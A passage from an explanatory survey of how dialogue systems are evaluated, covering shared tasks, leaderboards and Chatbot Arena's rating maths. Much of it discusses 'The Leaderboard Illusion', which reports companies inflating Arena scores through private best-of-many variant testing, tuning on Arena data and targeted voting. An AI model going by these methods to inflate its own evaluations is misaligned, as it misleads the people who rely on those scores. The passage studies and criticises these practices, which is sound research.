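where rejection means staying silent when nobody is addressing the system. Cookie_asr won with 76.6, ahead of Badcat with 73.5. Badcat was better at handling interruptions (89.7 to 79.3) but much worse at rejection (57.8 to 72.2). If the organisers had given interruptions a weight of 0.6 and rejection 0.2, Badcat would have won by 79.9 to 78.0. The published table includes the separate scores, so developers who care more about one ability can work out their own ranking.

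As of June 2026, DSTC's website had no dates for a thirteenth edition, only a note to stay tuned. DSTC12's call for proposals closed 15 months before its workshop. On the same schedule, a call that closed in June 2026 would lead to a workshop in late 2027.

### What shared tasks achieved and why they lapse

Shared tasks have produced many comparisons that no single team would have made, such as separate rankings of nine travel systems, 27 trackers and 23 chatbots by people who hadn't built them. Later researchers also reused the data. Yeh and colleagues tested 23 automatic metrics partly on rated replies from DSTC6 and DSTC9, and Meng and Chen were still using ConvAI2's data in 2026.

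ConvAI2 is a clear example of researchers learning something from a shared task that they couldn't easily have learned alone. A team that published only its own automatic scores would have had no reason to suspect that its chatbot asked too many questions.

Some of these evaluations stopped because of the resources they required. Communicator needed government money, a free phone line and systems that ran for six months without constant attention. The Alexa Prize needed a company with a huge number of users. But resources can't be the whole explanation, since ConvAI2 needed only 100 short conversations per chatbot in its final round and DSTC12 relied on a few students.

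A bigger problem for DSTC12 was that only three of the eleven teams registered for its evaluation track took part, compared with nine groups in the first challenge. Teams may have less reason to spend months on an entry when a prompt to an existing model can beat it. A ranking of two entries shows little about which methods work. HumDial's 15 submissions suggest that interest is still strong where the technology is new and there is no obvious easy solution.

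Test sets also become outdated. DSTC12's chatbots were already old by the time of the workshop, and a metric that worked on them might fail on newer ones, as the drop in correlations on the test set suggests. Once the organisers publish the test conversations, later models may train on them. Organisers can replace the test set each time, as the DSTC series did, but then nobody can compare scores between years. ConvAI's best chatbot, for example, scored 2.7 in 2017 and 3.1 in 2018, but the chatbots discussed Wikipedia articles the first year and personal interests the second, so the difference doesn't measure how much chatbots improved.

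Finally, shared tasks often leave out the systems that most people use. ConvAI2 required source code, which a company with a commercial assistant is unlikely to hand over. HumDial left leading commercial models for a later paper. A shared task can therefore show which entry was best, but not whether it was as good as the assistants most people use.

The DSTC12 organisers have kept both tasks in their track open on Codabench, an online competition platform, so teams that missed the deadline can still be scored on the same test.

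## Public leaderboards and the objections to them

A shared task ends when the organisers publish the results, so a system finished a month later can't be included. A leaderboard stays open, and anyone with a new system can have it scored the same way as the older ones. Patlan and colleagues wanted one for dialogue, modelled on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses at what each photo showed. The winner's error rate was about 26% in 2011, 15% in 2012 and under 3% in 2017. It was immediately clear that the 2012 winner, a deep neural network, was a big step forward. Patlan and colleagues suggest that language researchers agree on a few benchmark problems, build datasets for them and set up leaderboards.

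They are also wary of leaderboards. They attribute most of the progress on existing ones to larger models and more data, and they doubt that gaining a few points a year on a measure of unproven use matters much. The comparison with ImageNet is also weaker than it looks, because a photo of a leopard has a correct label regardless of what the program said about the previous photo, while a chatbot's reply has no such fixed answer to be checked against. A dialogue leaderboard therefore needs a metric, a model judge or people to score replies, and any flaw in the scoring method affects every entry.

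### A leaderboard for metrics

Researchers at the 2021 NSF workshop on dialogue evaluation proposed a narrower plan, a permanent leaderboard for automatic metrics. Mehri and colleagues write in the workshop's report that better metrics rarely catch on because a researcher who adopts one must either rerun older systems to score them with it or publish a result that nobody can compare with earlier work. Most avoid both by reporting the usual metric. The workshop's participants hoped that a leaderboard with code and documentation for each metric would make switching easier. They strongly recommended a working group that would meet regularly, set up the leaderboard and keep adding data, because systems had nearly matched non-expert people on earlier language benchmarks soon after those benchmarks were released.

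No such group or permanent leaderboard seems to have followed. Researchers kept comparing metrics in competitions, but fewer teams took part. Nine entered the DSTC10 metrics task, which the workshop report mentions, and two entered the one at DSTC12. The DSTC12 task, which its organisers left open on Codabench, is probably the closest thing to what the workshop wanted.

### Keeping scores or keeping replies

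DialoGLUE, which Mehri, Eric and Hakkani-Tür released in 2020, is a conventional leaderboard. It combines seven existing datasets that test task-oriented systems on skills such as recognising what the user wants and tracking the dialogue state. The measure varies by dataset, and the headline score is the average of the seven results. A team that gains seven points on one dataset and nothing elsewhere therefore raises its headline score as much as a team that gains one point on each. None of the datasets requires the system to write a reply, so DialoGLUE ranks systems on language understanding, not on the whole task of holding a dialogue.

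Sedoc and colleagues tried a different design in 2019 with ChatEval. Researchers uploaded their chatbot's replies to a standard set of prompts. The site published the replies, scored them with automatic metrics, and had crowdworkers compare them with another chatbot's. A large group of researchers started GEM in 2021 to evaluate text generation more broadly. It also collects systems' outputs on common datasets, and it reports many measures without naming an overall winner. Only one of the 11 datasets in its first version was about dialogue.

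If replies are stored, anyone can later apply a better metric to them, as Nekvinda and Dušek did with most of the MultiWOZ systems they compared. This removes the obstacle that the workshop described. But neither ChatEval nor GEM seems to have become a routine part of publishing a dialogue paper.

Papers with Code, a website that Meta owned from 2019, covered far more datasets but had far less control over how scores were computed. It linked papers to their code and collected their scores in public tables, one for each dataset and measure. Because the scores came from the papers, neighbouring scores could come from different scripts, as in the early MultiWOZ results table. Meta closed the site in July 2025 and doesn't seem to have published a detailed reason. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a successor, Trending Papers. It mainly helps people find popular papers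 and their code, so it doesn't fully replace the results tables.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The most visible shared ranking of conversational AI is now Chatbot Arena, which its operator, LMArena, launched in May 2023. The site and the company are now both called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets replies from two unnamed language models, and votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Nobody has to agree on test questions or reference responses, and the same kind of voter judges every model.

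Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each language model gets a rating *R*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, its rating should be about 70 points higher. If B also wins 60 of 100 against C, then A should be 141 points above C and win about 69% of votes against it, even if the two have never been compared directly.

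| Lead in rating | Expected share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% |
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 35 points | 55% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The leading models have very similar scores. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in its *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488. By the formula, Gemini would win about 53% of votes against the seventh-placed model and 56% against the 22nd. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another.

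Arena publishes a margin of error with each rating. For a model facing opponents of about its own strength, the standard error after *n* votes is roughly

$$SE \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

rating points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the least Arena requires before it lists a model, and about 2 after 27,000. IT之家 reported a margin of ±5 for Claude Fable 5 in September 2026 after 27,189 votes, which implies a standard error of about 2.5. To show reliably that one model is two points better than another, each would need more than 200,000 votes.

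### Private tests and the best of ten

The best-known critique of the ranking, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), examined about two million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

Singh and colleagues' main finding was that Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and publish a score only for the version they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. They identified the owners by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

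Why this matters is easiest to see with ten identical copies of one model. Each copy's measured rating is the model's true rating plus some error from the limited number of votes. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one copy's error is below *z* standard errors, the chance that all ten are below it is

$$P(\text{largest error} \le z) = \Phi(z)^{10}$$

Each copy has a probability of Φ(1.5) = 0.933 of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above the model's true rating. The probability that all ten copies do so is 0.933 to the tenth power, which is almost exactly one half. The best of the ten therefore scores at least 1.5 standard errors above the true rating half the time, and its average lead is 1.54 standard errors. With 27 copies, the average lead is about 2 standard errors. After 1,000 votes, taking the best of ten copies would add about 17 points to the model's rating. In the November ranking,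 17 extra points would have put the seventh-placed model level with the second.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by secretly submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, which Cohere considered about equally good, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

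LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

LMArena has a better argument about how long the benefit lasts. A model keeps collecting votes after its release, and the selection does not bias these new votes. If the first 1,000 votes gave a model an undeserved 17 points, 1,000 new votes would reduce the gain to about 8, and 9,000 would reduce it to less than 2. LMArena's simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as votes accumulate. The simple formula gives about 14 for the same case.

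Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are much larger but hard to rely on. They report about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another, and these figures can't both come from the same spread between variants. LMArena objected that the figures depend on a spread the researchers chose themselves.

Real variants do differ, and the part of the gain that comes from those differences doesn't fade as more votes come in. Suppose a company's ten variants differ in true rating by a standard deviation of 15 points, and it picks the best after 1,000 votes each. The winner will on average score about 29 points above the group's average, of which 19 are real and 10 are luck. LMArena considers the 19 points legitimate because the benchmark is meant to help companies find their best models. But a rival that tests only one variant can't make this gain, and the variant that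 Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other people.

Meta's Llama 4 shows that the model entered on a leaderboard can differ from the one available to the public. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that the version Meta entered in spring 2025 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version to the site.

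### Tuning to the voters and leaked prompts

Every vote also produces data. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt sent to that model, while others may have to rely on public releases or ask for a 20% share. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) shared 29.7%. On some days, one OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of the votes, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

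LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of votes, not the 8.8% it attributed to Singh and colleagues. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones. They give 8.9% for fully open-source models, and the two groups add up to 38.6%.

To test whether such data helps, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model. They differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena:

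| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version with the most Arena data won more than twice as often on these prompts but did no better on the exam questions in MMLU. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the result isn't a gain on the leaderboard itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, although rankings on ArenaHard closely follow those on the site. The model may also have become better at answering people's questions, which exam questions would hardly measure.

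Fresh prompts only partly protect a live leaderboard from leaked test data, because people keep asking the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

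Votes can also be dishonest. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned to recognise a model from its replies and could then deliberately vote for it. Arena now discards conversations in which the user tries to identify the model, as well as votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. These filters will catch crude attempts, but it is hard to know how many careful ones they miss.

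### Models that leave the ranking

Arena can't keep testing every old model. Singh and colleagues compared the official list of retired models with the votes and found that, besides the 47 models listed, another 205 had almost stopped appearing without any announcement. Removal was somewhat more common for open-weight (88%) and fully open-source models (89%) than for proprietary ones (80%).

A retired model keeps the rating it earned from older prompts, even as the mix of prompts changes. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, and Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian but retired in 2023 would be underrated today, because it can't win votes on the newer Russian prompts.

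Singh and colleagues simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task. When all four models competed throughout, the method recovered the right order. When one dropped out halfway, just before the second kind of task became common, the order of the four changed completely. The simulation used large differences between tasks (one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the real effect is probably smaller. The method fails altogether if two groups of models are never compared with each other, because there is then no way to tell how far apart their ratings should be.

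Old ratings on Arena are therefore a rough guide at best to how much systems have improved over the years.

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the company, which can withdraw a variant during testing |
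| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Companies may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Sample models fairly | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has become more open about removals but has not changed the practice that critics most urgently wanted changed. Private testing is also a large part of the site's work. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Only 20% of votes must compare two public models.

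Arena has made other changes that reduce the damage. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to pairings that occur very often, so that a model doesn't gain just because the site shows it more. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. If a company releases a different model from the one it tested on the site before release, Arena removes the score.

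An April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), said that Arena showed new and leading models more often. The current text no longer mentions this practice but does not rule it out. Outsiders can rerun the public ranking program, but only on the portion of the votes that Arena releases.

### Votes swayed by style

People may vote for a reply because it is long, neatly formatted or flattering. Some model judges also favor long replies, but a human voter's liking for a style may be a real preference. If two models are equally helpful but one writes longer replies, and voters choose the longer reply 60% of the time, the wordier model would be rated 70 points higher.

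Arena corrects for this on its chat leaderboard by adding style to the formula:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here θ is each model's strength, *x* measures a feature of its reply, such as length, and γ, which the program estimates from all the votes, is the advantage that feature brings. In the example, γ would account for all 70 points and the two models would tie.

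The correction works if length doesn't make a reply more useful. If longer replies are also more useful, the program can't fully separate the two effects and may underrate a model that writes them. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it turned off the correction for search while it studied the matter. A reader comparing a model's ratings on the two leaderboards would be comparing different formulas as well as different tasks.

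### One number for many purposes

The workshop report says there is no universal definition of good dialogue, and the importance of each quality depends on the application and even on the user. A single ranking applies one set of weights to everybody, although another set might produce a different winner, as in HumDial's full-duplex track. Arena's voters choose the weights without knowing it. Arena has responded by publishing more rankings. Since November 2025 it has had separate ones for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law. These are more useful to a hospital than the overall ranking, but each rests on fewer votes, so its margins of error are wider, and none of them scores particular qualities such as consistency or empathy.

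### How much of dialogue the rankings cover

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the more basic objection that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a reply is to typical users with typical questions, not how well a system handles long tasks with consequences. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users tend to be software developers and that the site accepts at most 12,000 characters. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none were about Chaucer.

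Arena has tried to include more real conversation. From March 2026, in 10% of sessions where a user was chatting with one model, it offered a choice between two models' next replies, and in May it began counting these votes. The prompts are longer and harder and come with an existing conversation. But the votes showed two new biases, towards the reply on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The second bias resembles a problem with recorded openings in dialogue tests, where a conversation started by one system is not a neutral test of others. Arena added both biases to its formula, as it had done with style.

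A separate ranking, Agent Arena, has scored models on longer working sessions since June 2026. One of its measures, steerability, at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. If model X made 20 mistakes over 100 turns and fixed 16 of them at once, while Y made two and fixed one, X would score 80% and Y only 50%, although Y made far fewer mistakes. In September 2026, Arena switched to judging every turn that it can. It also said it would rescore earlier results under the new definition, which it can do because it has records of the old sessions.

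Most dialogue papers couldn't use Arena even if it measured the right things. Its current policy admits only "first-party foundation models" that are available to the public worldwide. A university team's booking assistant or tutoring system built on somebody else's model would apparently not qualify, and a small research model wouldn't either if the team can't keep it online for 30 days. The team could use Arena to choose a model to build on, but not to find out whether its system is better than the best one published last year.

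Researchers may accept such mismatches because a ranking is convenient. A commenter on Reiter's *good leaderboards gamed* (2025), a blog post by a text generation researcher, said cynically that the field wants numbers and doesn't really care whether they predict real-world usefulness.

### A ranking compared with stored replies

A public store of systems' replies, scored on several measures, would suit research papers better than one ranking. Readers who care about correctness and readers who care about empathy could use the same data for different purposes. A ranking that keeps only final scores can't be repaired if someone finds a fault in the measure. The replies would need little storage, since 1,000 replies of 100 words take up less than a megabyte.

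Publishing several measures lets a team emphasise whichever one it wins on, which brings back the problem Khayrallah and colleagues found. A store should therefore fix its main measures before anyone submits and show all of them for every system. Human raters would still have to judge some of the older replies again alongside the new ones.

Stored replies are also easier to fake than live votes. Authors who generate the replies on their own computers could pick the best of several attempts or edit them by hand. Organisers can reduce the risk by running the systems themselves, as ConvAI2's did, but this would exclude most commercial systems. As in any public test, the prompts must also be replaced regularly, and some old systems must answer the new prompts so that later results can be compared with earlier ones.

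The biggest limitation, shared by every test on fixed prompts, is that stored replies can show which system writes the better next message but not which one is better to talk to. Researchers still need live conversations for that, and there a ranking by votes has an advantage, because Arena attracts people who bring their own questions, at a scale that no university could pay for.
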